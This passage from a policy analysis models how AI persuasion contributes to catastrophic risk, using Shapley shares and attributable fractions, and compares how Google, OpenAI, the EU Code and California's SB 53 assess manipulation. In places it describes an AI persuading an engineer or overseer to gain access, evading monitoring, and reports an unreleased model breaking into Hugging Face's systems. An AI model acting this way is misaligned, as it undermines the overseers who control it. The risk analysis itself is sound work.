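| t, M, c | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

In the top row, a prepared attacker with no way in cannot attack, so c alone adds nothing. Adding persuasion raises the probability to 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.030, and then adding the technical route raises it to 0.065. Each factor's contribution is averaged over every order in which the three can be added. The averages sum to 0.065, and the Shapley shares of that total are 54% for c, 31% for t and 15% for persuasion.

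The biological attack needs both b and M, so they get half of its 0.006 each. The same procedure for loss of control gives 0.010 to l, 0.005 to M and 0.004 to s. Persuasion's total over the three hazards is 0.010 + 0.003 + 0.005 = 0.018, or 20% of the summed risk of 0.090. Its removal share of the same sum is 0.030 ÷ 0.090 = 33%. (It was 32% of the probability of at least one catastrophe.)

The sum, which is the expected number of catastrophes, is convenient here because Shapley shares calculated separately for each hazard can then be added. This additivity is one of four conditions that the Shapley method satisfies. The other three are that the shares add up to the total, factors that always contribute equally get equal shares, and a factor that never contributes gets nothing. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* notes that the Shapley value is provably the only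 solution that satisfies its defining conditions.

Researchers in other fields have adopted the idea. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) describes an importance measure that uses Shapley values to divide a system's loss of reliability among its deteriorating components. Epidemiologists have an equivalent called the average attributable fraction, which *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) traces to a 1995 paper by Eide and Gefeller.

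### Objections to Shapley shares

A Shapley share is meant to divide a total, and a removal share is meant to predict the effect of an intervention. Persuasion's Shapley share is 20%, but removing persuasion would reduce the expected number of catastrophes by 33%. Readers who see "persuasion: 20%" in a chart will probably assume that stopping persuasion would eliminate only a fifth of the risk.

Shapley shares also depend on how finely the modeller divides the other factors. Suppose a modeller splits c into two necessary conditions, having a motive and having working malware, without changing their joint probability of 0.10. Persuasion's Shapley share of the cyberattack risk falls from 15% to 10%, because there are now more orders of adding the factors in which another necessary condition is still missing when persuasion is added. Its removal share stays at 23%. A modeller could therefore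 make persuasion look less important by splitting the other factors. Treating the two conditions as one factor when dividing the risk prevents this, but the modeller still has to decide which conditions belong together.

Orders in which persuasion comes first may also seem irrelevant, because attackers and vulnerable software existed long before persuasive AI. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, propose dividing the total according to a single sequence of effects instead. Persuasion then gets 0.015 of the cyberattack's 0.065 if it comes last, and 0.030 if the order is c, M, t. Using a single order is reasonable when there is a clear reason for it, such as the order in which defences will be introduced. Otherwise, whoever chooses the order can double or halve persuasion's share.

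Rothman and Greenland's discussion of yellow shanks, a trait that some strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn, suggests a more basic objection. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains and sees the trait in only one thinks it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds yellow corn to some of the birds, thinks it is environmental. The trait requires both the genes and the corn, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet.

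The biological attack has the same structure. Its Shapley shares are half for b and half for M, and would be the same if b were a hundred times less likely. The split is equal because both are necessary, so the modeller learns nothing new about persuasion from it. It seems best to treat Shapley shares as a convention for dividing risk, which can be fair without measuring how much each factor contributed.

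Shapley shares may still be useful for checking a model. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants considered Shapley value stability analysis promising. A modeller could calculate the shares from each expert's estimates and compare the rankings. If persuasion came third for every expert, its rank would not depend on whose estimates the modeller used. The ranking could still be wrong if the experts all used a tree that left out an important route.

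### Persuasion as a risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to measure persuasion's contribution without dividing the total risk among its causes. In *The Precipice* (2020), he distinguishes dangers that could directly destroy humanity's long-term potential, such as an engineered pandemic, from risk factors, which make such a catastrophe more likely. His main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He measures a factor's contribution by comparing the total risk at the factor's present level with the total risk at its minimum level.

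Ord puts existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and estimates that great-power war accounts for more than one percentage point of it. This is more than he assigns to most of the specific dangers he examines, even though war would contribute mainly by making other dangers worse.

If the minimum level of persuasion is zero, the risk attributable to persuasion under Ord's comparison is 0.0876 − 0.0595 = 0.028. This is more than the entire risk from loss of control (0.019) or the biological attack (0.006). Someone choosing what to work on can compare the 0.028 with the risk from each hazard, but can't add it to the hazards' probabilities, because those already include it.

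Because Ord's method compares totals, it can also cover indirect effects. If persuasion recruited a fifth of the people who were ready to launch a cyberattack, removing persuasion would close one of the two routes and also reduce c from 0.10 to 0.08. The probability of a cyberattack would then fall to 0.04 instead of 0.05. Ferguson and colleagues make a similar adjustment in epidemiology, using a Bayesian network to include a risk factor's effects on other factors later in the causal chain. Researchers usually leave these effects out.

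### The baseline for attribution

A baseline of zero for persuasion is unrealistic, because con artists and corrupt recruiters would exist without AI. An estimate of what AI adds has to account for them, and an estimate of what one new model adds also has to account for the other models attackers could use.

Suppose that attackers would succeed at persuasion with probability 0.10 if they had no AI and 0.25 if they had only the AI models already available. With a new model, they succeed with probability 0.30, the value of M used so far. For the cyberattack and the biological attack together, the expected number of catastrophes is now 0.071, and the comparisons are:

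| What is removed | M without it | Expected catastrophes without it | Reduction | Share of 0.071 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All persuasion | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0210 | 30% |
| All use of AI for persuasion | 0.10 | 0.0570 | 0.0140 | 20% |
| The new model only | 0.25 | 0.0675 | 0.0035 | 5% |

A critic who blamed the new model for 30% of the risk would be blaming it for everything that human fraudsters and older models could do. The developer could correctly claim that the new model accounts for only 5%.

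However, a baseline that includes existing models rises with each release. If four releases in a row each raised M by 0.05, each developer could say that its model added only 0.0035, but together the four would have added 0.014. Simultaneous releases can make the problem worse. Suppose two developers release equally persuasive models on the same day, and attackers succeed with probability 0.30 whether they have one model or both. Each developer could show that withholding its own model would make no difference, although withholding both would remove up to 0.014. A Shapley calculation would attribute half of the increase to each developer, which seems fairer than attributing none to either. It seems sensible to report both the increase over existing models and the increase over a fixed baseline, such as no AI or the models available at a given date.

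"Available" should mean that the attacker could use the model for this purpose. A model that anyone can download and run belongs in the baseline. One that only a few vetted customers can use belongs there only if the attacker is likely to be among them. A model that usually refuses to write fraudulent messages should be included only to the extent that attackers can get around the refusals.

Murray and colleagues use attackers with little or no AI as their baseline. This works for measuring what AI as a whole adds, but it would overstate what a single new model adds. The baseline is also becoming harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers build AI into their work in ways that outsiders can't see. Researchers may then have to recruit people and compare their performance with and without AI.

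The table leaves out loss of control because no human con artist can take the AI system's place in that hazard. Removing the AI system would remove the whole hazard, including parts unrelated to persuasion. A better comparison would be with an otherwise identical system that was worse at persuading people, or that couldn't contact those who could give it more access.

### Choosing a measure for a decision

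To decide whether a defence is worth its cost, people need to know how much it would reduce the risk. The removal share is only an upper limit on that reduction, since no defence will stop all persuasion. If a measure halved M to 0.15 for every hazard, the probability of at least one catastrophe would fall by 0.094 × 0.15 = 0.014, or 16%. Training a company's help-desk staff would achieve less, because it would not stop a microbiologist from being persuaded. If the training halved M for the cyberattack alone, the probability of a cyberattack would fall by 0.0075.

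The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards therefore recommends calculating the effect of each option directly where possible, and using importance measures otherwise. It calls the choice of measure "somewhat arbitrary" and warns that incomplete models distort the results. The invented model is incomplete because it leaves out standalone manipulation risk. Including that risk would increase persuasion's removal share, perhaps by a lot.

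The value of a defence also depends on which others are already in place. If engineers had already closed the technical route, preventing persuasion would remove a further 49% of the original risk, compared with 32% if that route were still open. Ferguson and colleagues call this kind of figure a sequential attributable fraction. A government that plans to improve software security anyway should therefore value a defence against persuasion at more than its removal share.

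A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the release would increase the risk over existing models and what the total risk would then be. The percentage of the risk that the new model accounts for is not enough, because 50% of a tiny risk might be acceptable while 5% of a large risk might not. Jackson and colleagues suggest that decisions about risk limits may require conservative assumptions and estimates of the upper end of the risk. Lower-bound or directional estimates may be enough for choosing between defences.

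A research budget shouldn't be divided by Shapley shares, even though they add up to 100%, because a cause responsible for a fifth of the risk may be hard to study or already well understood. Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with rough estimates, calculating Birnbaum importance and then looking for better data on the events that score highest. That ranking should also account for how uncertain each event's probability is. The Birnbaum importance of b is nearly three times that of M, but varying b from 0.005 to 0.05 changes the total by only about 0.012, while varying M from 0.1 to 0.6 changes it by 0.047. If those ranges reflect the uncertainty, evidence about persuasion would narrow the estimate of total risk more than evidence about b would.

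Better evidence is most valuable when it could change a decision. With M between 0.1 and 0.6, the total lies between 0.069 and 0.116. If a regulator's limit were 0.12, the total would be below it for any M in that range. If the limit were 0.10, the decision would depend on whether M was above or below 0.43, so a good experiment on persuasion could be very valuable.

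## Where company and legal frameworks assess manipulation

In a frontier safety framework, a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests its most advanced models for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers usually group these capabilities into risk domains, such as cyber and CBRN, and set a threshold in each domain at which they must add safeguards. Where they put manipulation in the framework affects who measures the persuasion steps in a catastrophe model and whether anyone has to act on the result.

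Companies and lawmakers have treated manipulation in four ways:

- as a separate risk domain with its own threshold
- as part of each hazard's assessment, so that a cyber team would test whether a model can deceive a help desk
- as a cross-cutting factor that assessors take into account in every domain
- as a matter for usage policy and monitoring, mostly after release

### A separate risk domain

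The best argument for a separate domain is that it makes somebody responsible for assessing manipulation. Teams that study cyberattacks or pathogens have no reason to study standalone manipulation risk. A threshold also commits the developer to testing for it before a release date is at stake.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three domains of misuse, alongside CBRN and cyber. A model reaches the manipulation threshold, which Google calls a Critical Capability Level, if by interacting with people it can systematically and substantially change what they believe and do in "identified high stakes contexts", and if that change is reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google introduced the threshold in version 3.0, in September 2025, and still calls it exploratory.

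Google assesses how close each new frontier model is to the company's thresholds before the first external release. If a model has reached one, Google needs a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. If it has reached none, Google treats the risk as acceptable.

Google doesn't list the high-stakes contexts in the framework or say how large a change is substantial, which leaves both to the assessor. Google DeepMind has linked its nine manipulation experiments to this threshold. One of them raised the share of people who invested a small bonus from 52% to 62%, but a reader can't tell whether that result would count towards the threshold.

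Google seems to have had mass persuasion in mind more than persuasion as a step in an attack. It recommends the same level of security against model theft for all three misuse domains. For manipulation, it argues against costlier security partly because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. That is reasonable for a campaign to change public opinion over several months, but a caller can persuade a help desk to reveal a password in ten minutes.

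The domain also covers only misuse. If a model persuaded an engineer to give it more access for its own purposes, the danger would belong to another domain, which combines machine-learning research with misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). That domain has a lower "tracked" level for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control. Google defines stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight, but doesn't mention persuading the overseer as one way to do that.

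Google uses different baselines for the threshold and the release decision. For the threshold, it measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can also consider what other publicly available models can do. A very persuasive model could cross the threshold and still be released with light safeguards, on the grounds that competitors' models are just as persuasive and have weaker safeguards. Comparing a model with those already available is a sensible way to estimate its marginal effect, but the baseline rises with each release.

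### Thresholds as minimal sets of capabilities

To set its thresholds, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then looks for "the minimal set of capabilities" that a model would need to follow them. This resembles finding minimal cut sets in a fault tree. Google's method works well when each path depends on one special skill, but less well for a skill that several paths share.

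A minimal set contains only what is necessary, so it can leave out a capability that adds risk. In the invented model, an attacker who is otherwise ready can get in by the technical route alone, so an assessor could define the cyber threshold entirely in terms of hacking. That threshold would miss persuasion, which raises the probability of a cyberattack from 0.05 to 0.065. To account for this, the assessor would need to recognise persuasion as a second sufficient route and test for it too.

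As written, Google's actual cyber threshold avoids this mistake because it depends on whether a model gives attackers enough uplift to cause additional harm on a severe scale, whatever skill provides the uplift. But whether a model is found to meet the threshold depends on the tests. Persuasion can't affect the score if a cyber evaluation contains only software to break into and nobody to deceive.

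The paths also require different levels of skill. Suppose, again with invented figures, that researchers had a reliable scale of persuasive ability from 0 to 100, and that a model needed 40 to deceive a help desk, 60 to sway an election and 80 to recruit a laboratory employee for a biological attack. A threshold of 40 would apply the safeguards for mass manipulation to models that could do little more than deceive a help desk. A threshold of 80 would come too late for two of the three paths. The phrase "identified high stakes contexts" lets Google use a different test for each context, which is probably the best solution, but the published threshold would then be several thresholds.

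Some paths might also need moderate skill at both hacking and persuasion, and a model could have enough of each while remaining below both thresholds. Modellers should therefore treat Google's threshold as a trigger for a decision. If Google announced that a model had not reached the manipulation level, setting M to zero would be a mistake, because M could fall anywhere in a wide range.

### OpenAI's move to usage policy and monitoring

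OpenAI tracked persuasion as a separate category in its first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from 2023, but later dropped the category. In that version, OpenAI made a dedicated team responsible for researching, testing, monitoring and forecasting the tracked risks, and for reporting regularly to an internal Safety Advisory Group.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company presented the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Goldman and Kahn reported in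 *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

OpenAI's stated reason is narrower, namely that persuasion risks don't meet its criteria for a tracked category. There are five criteria, and the company doesn't say which of them persuasion fails. The answer probably differs between persuasion as a harm and persuasion as a step:

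| Criterion | Mass manipulation as the harm | Persuasion as a step in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is an identifiable path to severe harm | Yes, but a long one | Yes |
| Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for harm | Weakly, because tests measure opinions and small choices | Partly, since phishing trials exist but trials on recruiting insiders don't |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Hard to show | Yes, if the attack is that severe |
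| Net new: impossible at that scale or cost, or for that actor, with the tools of about 2021 | Arguably, because of scale and cost | Arguably, for the same reason |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once or cannot prevent it afterwards | Often not | Yes, if the attack's harm is |

For mass manipulation, OpenAI has a good case under its own rules. Opinions usually change gradually, and other people can argue back. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again months after their experiments, most of AI's effect on opinions had faded. Elections are the hardest example for OpenAI because the result is hard to reverse even if voters later change their minds.

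The criteria are a much weaker reason to ignore persuasion as a step in an attack. A stolen password would not be expected to kill thousands of people by itself, but it matters because of what the attacker does next. OpenAI already tracks cyberattacks and biological weapons, so removing persuasion as a separate category would do little damage if those two categories covered the deception an attacker needs.

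OpenAI could also have moved persuasion into an intermediate group. Version 2 of its framework introduced "research categories" for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, or that cause no direct harm but could weaken other safeguards. For these, the company promises to develop threat models and better tests, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It moved nuclear and radiological risks into this group but removed persuasion from the framework altogether. That seems hard to justify, since poor measurement is the obvious weakness of the evidence on persuasion.

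The strongest case for relying on usage policy and monitoring is that influence operations depend on much more than a model's skill. A test on single conversations can't show how many accounts someone controls or whether they all repeat the same story, but a company monitoring its own service can sometimes find out. OpenAI also argues that many problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as work on content provenance, which lets people check where an image or a piece of text came from.

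Monitoring could also help catastrophe modellers with one of the worst gaps in their data, which is how many people attempt persuasion. Experiments measure only how often it works. SaferAI's experts disagreed most about quantities of this kind. If a developer published the number and size of the fraudulent campaigns it had found, modellers would have a starting point, although the figures would leave out campaigns the developer had missed.

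The main drawback of monitoring is that it usually starts after people have the model. It can't measure a success rate before release, and it doesn't work on a model that an attacker has stolen or downloaded. The people who monitor the service may also miss manipulation, because a script for befriending a laboratory employee looks much like a script for befriending anyone else, and the crucial conversation may take place by telephone.

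A usage policy also binds only users, so if a model tries to persuade people on its own behalf, there is no user to ban. The Model Spec does apply to the model's own behaviour, and OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version has five core values, including honesty and human agency, and under it, models should help users make their own decisions. A model that followed it would rarely manipulate anyone. But OpenAI acknowledged that its models don't yet fully reflect the document, so modellers can't treat it as evidence of how the models behave.

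Removing persuasion also reduced what OpenAI has promised to disclose. Under version 2, the company publishes capability evaluations for each tracked category with each major release. It runs them on versions of the model that rarely refuse requests, to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve. It has made no such promise for persuasion, so outsiders have no assurance of regular results from which to estimate M.

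Keeping the category might not have achieved much, however. Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviewed version 2 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought it was structured more sensibly than the old version. But he complained that its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If he is right, the main loss from dropping the category was probably the regular testing.

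### The 2026 governance framework and the promised rewrite

OpenAI brought manipulation back into its documents in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements in Europe and California. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four categories of systemic risk, alongside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control.

OpenAI treats harmful manipulation differently from the other three categories. For each of those, it describes three tiers of capability and estimates the probability and severity of harm. For manipulation it does neither. Under the heading for the manipulation tier, it instead writes that its approach is still exploratory and repeats that monitoring after release may be more suitable than testing before it.

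OpenAI defines harmful manipulation mainly as influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. This leaves most enabling steps to the other categories. Its loss-of-control tiers mention an ability to deceive, but the examples involve hiding mistakes in software and evading monitoring systems, not persuading the person in charge.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the governance framework, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. A few months later, in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. By then, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, called Astra, appeared to be nearing the highest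 threshold for cyber capability.

OpenAI described the plan more mildly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying it intended to "evolve" the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security measures. Its new monitoring systems look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The last category might cover a model that manipulated an employee to escape its restrictions, but OpenAI doesn't mention persuasion in the plan.

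On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company used its existing framework to designate Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety cases and wider monitoring, which by then covered every internal use of the company's frontier models with tools. The company had apparently still not published a rewritten framework, so the April 2025 rules on persuasion seem to remain in force, supplemented by the untiered category of May 2026.

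### Part of each hazard's assessment

The team that assesses a hazard is best placed to ask who has to be persuaded, and of what, and it knows which other barriers an attacker would still face. In the invented model, removing persuasion would prevent every biological attack but only 23% of cyberattacks, so the same persuasion score means something different for each team. Assessing persuasion within each hazard domain also makes double counting less likely, because each attack is counted in only one domain.

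OpenAI uses this approach to some extent. Its Preparedness Framework has a research category called Long-range Autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. This includes successful social engineering "when needed". If a model has this ability and also has High or Critical capability in a tracked category, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment.

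Under this condition, skill at deceiving people matters only in combination with a dangerous capability. That is a reasonable way to treat an enabling step, and the dangerous-capability requirement is now met for cyber, since OpenAI has designated Astra as Critical there. But the category covers only models that act without human direction. Persuasion is just as useful to an attack when a human fraudster asks the model what to say next, and that case belongs in a different category.

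OpenAI could assess manipulation under its cyber category. The High threshold in that category includes automating cyber operations from end to end against reasonably well-defended targets, and many such operations begin by deceiving someone. Whether OpenAI counts the deception depends on how it tests for the threshold.

The biological category seems less likely to include persuasion. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It tests whether a model can provide sensitive information at each stage, such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure, and whether it can use tools for tasks such as ordering materials online. In the invented model, the attack fails without one person's help. A test of laboratory knowledge would measure part of b but not M.

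This shows the main drawback of leaving persuasion to each hazard's team. Specialists tend to test what they know how to test, so biologists are unlikely to design a good experiment on recruitment. Nobody in a cyber or biology team is responsible for standalone manipulation. The teams may also make inconsistent assumptions. If the cyber team assumes that M is 0.5 and the biology team assumes 0.1, the difference might reflect how much harder it is to recruit a microbiologist than to deceive a help desk, or only a lack of coordination between the teams.

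### A cross-cutting factor

Treating persuasion as a cross-cutting factor would best fit the mathematics of a shared capability. Persuasion would be the common parent in a Bayesian network, so researchers could test it once and use the result to update the probability of every hazard. If a new model raised M from 0.3 to 0.45, the probability of a cyberattack would rise from 0.065 to 0.0725, of loss of control from 0.019 to 0.0235, and of a biological attack from 0.006 to 0.009.

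Google already describes skill at machine-learning research as a possible "cross-cutting risk factor" for several pathways to severe harm, including misuse and misalignment. It also says that risk assessment will necessarily involve cross-cutting capabilities such as agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding. It does not name persuasion in either case, although persuasion could contribute to most of the hazards in its framework.

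It makes sense to treat machine-learning research as special, because a model that did it well might help produce successors that are better at everything, including hacking, biology and persuasion. Persuasion is useful more narrowly, only where a person is an obstacle. But that is a difference of degree, and persuasion is arguably more like research skill than like a CBRN weapon, which is the end of a pathway.

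A cross-cutting factor has no natural threshold. Whether an M of 0.45 is acceptable depends on c, b and l, so a persuasion team can't decide alone. Everyone may also consider the factor relevant while nobody takes responsibility for it. A developer can avoid both problems, as Google has with machine-learning research. Google has set two thresholds for that capability, one for speeding up AI development and one for automating it, and recommends stricter security for both than for any of its misuse domains.

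Persuasion would be harder to capture in a single score, because persuasiveness varies greatly with the target and the request. A developer could measure general ability centrally and then ask each domain's team to estimate what that ability means for a help desk, a laboratory or a model's overseers. This would take more work than either approach alone. Someone would still have to assess standalone manipulation, because treating persuasion only as a factor in other hazards leaves out the harm that manipulation does by itself.

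### What the European Code requires

European rules combine two of these approaches. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the safety obligations in the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* include an online copy of the safety chapter and a statement from its chairs, who describe the Code as voluntary and say they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to these obligations.

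According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires developers to always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. In a separate appendix on sources of systemic risk, Samwald and colleagues also list the capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The Code therefore treats persuasion both as a risk domain and as a capability that can contribute to other risks.

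Their definition of harmful manipulation is also wider than OpenAI's, because it covers attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. An AI system that deceived a minister during a military crisis would fit this definition without running a campaign to change public opinion. A laboratory technician probably wouldn't count as a high-stakes decision-maker, even if a biological attack depended on the technician's decision.

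For each specified risk, a developer that signs the Code must do the following:

1. Write scenarios in which the harm could happen.
2. Gather relevant information from outside the model, for example from incident records and expert interviews.
3. Test the model with methods that are at least state of the art.
4. Model the risk, building on the scenarios, again with methods that are at least state of the art.
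5. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
6. Continue to monitor the risk after release.

The developer must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. It must also define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. Developers may use other criteria for a risk that doesn't suit tiers, unless it is one of the four specified risks.

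OpenAI's governance framework appears to fall short of this for manipulation. OpenAI presents the document as the public summary of its framework under the Code, but it has no manipulation tiers, and OpenAI says in it that it currently estimates probability and severity only for the other three categories. OpenAI also prefers monitoring to tests before release, which fits badly with a rule that requires both. The EU's AI Office receives an unredacted version of each signatory's framework, so OpenAI may have given it more detail about the tiers, but that version probably doesn't include estimates that OpenAI says it doesn't make.

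Even a poor first tier seems better than none, because it gives critics something specific to improve. OpenAI could fairly object that an arbitrary tier would be worse than none, since it might reassure people without measuring anything important. But the Code requires little precision. A developer can express its estimate as a single word, such as "moderate", or as a range of probabilities. Google's exploratory threshold shows that a company can publish a tier and admit that it may change.

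The Code has weaker requirements for enabling steps. Developers following it analyse the sources of risk when they look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones. For those four, it requires an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail. The text in the Future of Life Institute's copy does not clearly forbid cyber scenarios that involve only software.

Developers must also decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each individual risk. This is the most useful requirement for a shared capability, because an overall judgement is difficult to defend without considering what the risks have in common. But the Code doesn't explain how to combine the risks, so a developer could meet the requirement with either a careful joint model or a paragraph of prose.

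### California's single-incident test

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law has no separate category for manipulation. OpenAI also uses its governance framework to comply with this law. The framework defines systemic risk to include a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident.

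This threshold is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion could more easily contribute to harm on this smaller scale. But the harm has to come from one incident, which describes an attack better than a campaign. If a persuasive system helped criminals to steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the total loss would be $2 billion, but it isn't clear whether that would count as one incident or 200,000.

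The classification also depends on whether the model acts on its own or on a person's instructions. OpenAI's loss-of-control category includes conduct by an autonomous model that would be extortion or theft if a human did it. If a model called a bank on its own initiative and talked staff into transferring $1 billion, that would fall under loss of control. If a fraudster had told the model to make the same call, the case would be hard to classify, because OpenAI's manipulation category focuses on public opinion and its cyber category on attacks against computer systems. In a catastrophe model, the two calls could share a persuasion step and much of the evidence.

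### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Placement of manipulation | Threshold | Evidence required | Treatment of enabling steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Separate misuse domain | One exploratory level: substantial, systematic change in beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm | Assessment before first external release; a safety case if the model reaches the level | Can count towards the CBRN and cyber thresholds, but Google requires no specific persuasion test there |
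| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Usage policy, Model Spec and monitoring | None | No persuasion evaluation required; OpenAI investigates misuse | Includes social engineering by autonomous models, in a research category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Separate category in name, monitoring in practice | None; tiers exist only for the other three categories | Mainly monitoring after release; no estimate of probability or severity | Includes deception under loss of control, mainly as evasion of monitoring |
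| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Specified systemic risk, and also a source of other risks | Developers must define measurable tiers | Scenarios, tests, risk modelling, estimates of probability and severity, and monitoring | Recognises persuasion as a source of risk, but doesn't explicitly require it in scenarios for other hazards |
| California's SB 53 | No separate category | None for manipulation; the law applies a general test of deaths or losses from a single incident | Developers publish their own methods for managing catastrophic risk | Depends on the incident to which persuasion contributes |

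## Steps that no risk domain assesses

None of the frameworks compared above clearly requires developers to test persuasion when they assess cyberattacks or biological attacks. A developer could follow its framework and still have no estimate of how often a model could persuade a help-desk worker or a laboratory employee to cooperate. Without that estimate, the developer can set the risk too low or too high, depending on how the person's decision fits into the attack pathway. Even if the estimate for each domain is correct, nobody may notice how much persuasion adds to the risk across all of them.

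### What a missing step does to an estimate

In the invented model, a cyber team that tests AI systems only against software will probably include only the technical route, and so estimate the probability of a cyberattack at 0.050 instead of 0.065.

The error grows as software gets safer. Suppose better security cuts the technical route's chance of working from 0.5 to 0.1. The cyber team would then report a risk of 0.010 and credit the security work with removing 80% of the risk. The true risk would have fallen by only 43%, from 0.065 to 0.037, because attackers could still use persuasion.

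A biology team is likely to make the opposite mistake. Its members know about pathogens and equipment, so they may assume that the attackers find a helper in a laboratory. This sets M to 1 and gives a probability of 0.020, more than three times the correct 0.006. That would be reasonable as a deliberate worst case, but the estimate can't change when persuasion improves, and any measure that made laboratory staff harder to recruit would appear worthless.

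The error is unlikely to show up in the historical record. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the probability of an attack, but the bound is loose. If the model's period is a year, the chance of fifty years without an attack is 36% at an annual risk of 0.020 and 74% at 0.006.

The two mistakes can also hide each other. The table gives the expected number of catastrophes if the cyber and biology teams both make their mistakes and the loss-of-control team makes none:

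| | Correct, M = 0.3 | With both mistakes, M = 0.3 | Correct, M = 0.6 | With both mistakes, M = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| Biological attack | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Loss of control | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Total | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.120 | 0.098 |

At M = 0.3, the total is almost exactly right. If a new AI system doubled M, the correct total would rise by 0.030, but the teams would report a rise of only 0.009. Checking the total only at M = 0.3 would not reveal this error.

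Persuasion can also go unnoticed when every team has modelled it correctly. Suppose a developer adds safeguards against a capability only if it raises the probability of some hazard by more than 0.02. Persuasion raises the probability of the cyberattack by 0.015, the biological attack by 0.006 and the loss of control by 0.009. Each team finds that its figure is below the limit, and nobody calculates the total, which is 0.030.

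The developer could reply that it never set a limit of 0.02 for all hazards together, and that three limits of 0.02 allow a total of up to 0.06. That might be a sensible policy, but somebody should choose it deliberately. Whether safeguards are required now depends on where the developer has drawn the boundaries between domains. If it assessed cyberattacks and loss of control together, persuasion's contribution would be 0.024 and the safeguards would be required, whereas if it divided cyberattacks into several smaller domains, persuasion could become much more dangerous without reaching any limit.

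### How people overlook missing branches

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether experts reviewing a fault tree would notice if a major branch were missing, using the familiar problem of a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later paper on how people judge risk, describes the design and results again.

They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how many of every 100 such failures each reason caused. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". They showed two other groups trees with three of the six main branches removed, and warned every group that the main branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

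People who noticed that branches were missing should have added those branches' share of failures to "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% in that category, but they put 14.0%. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

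| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

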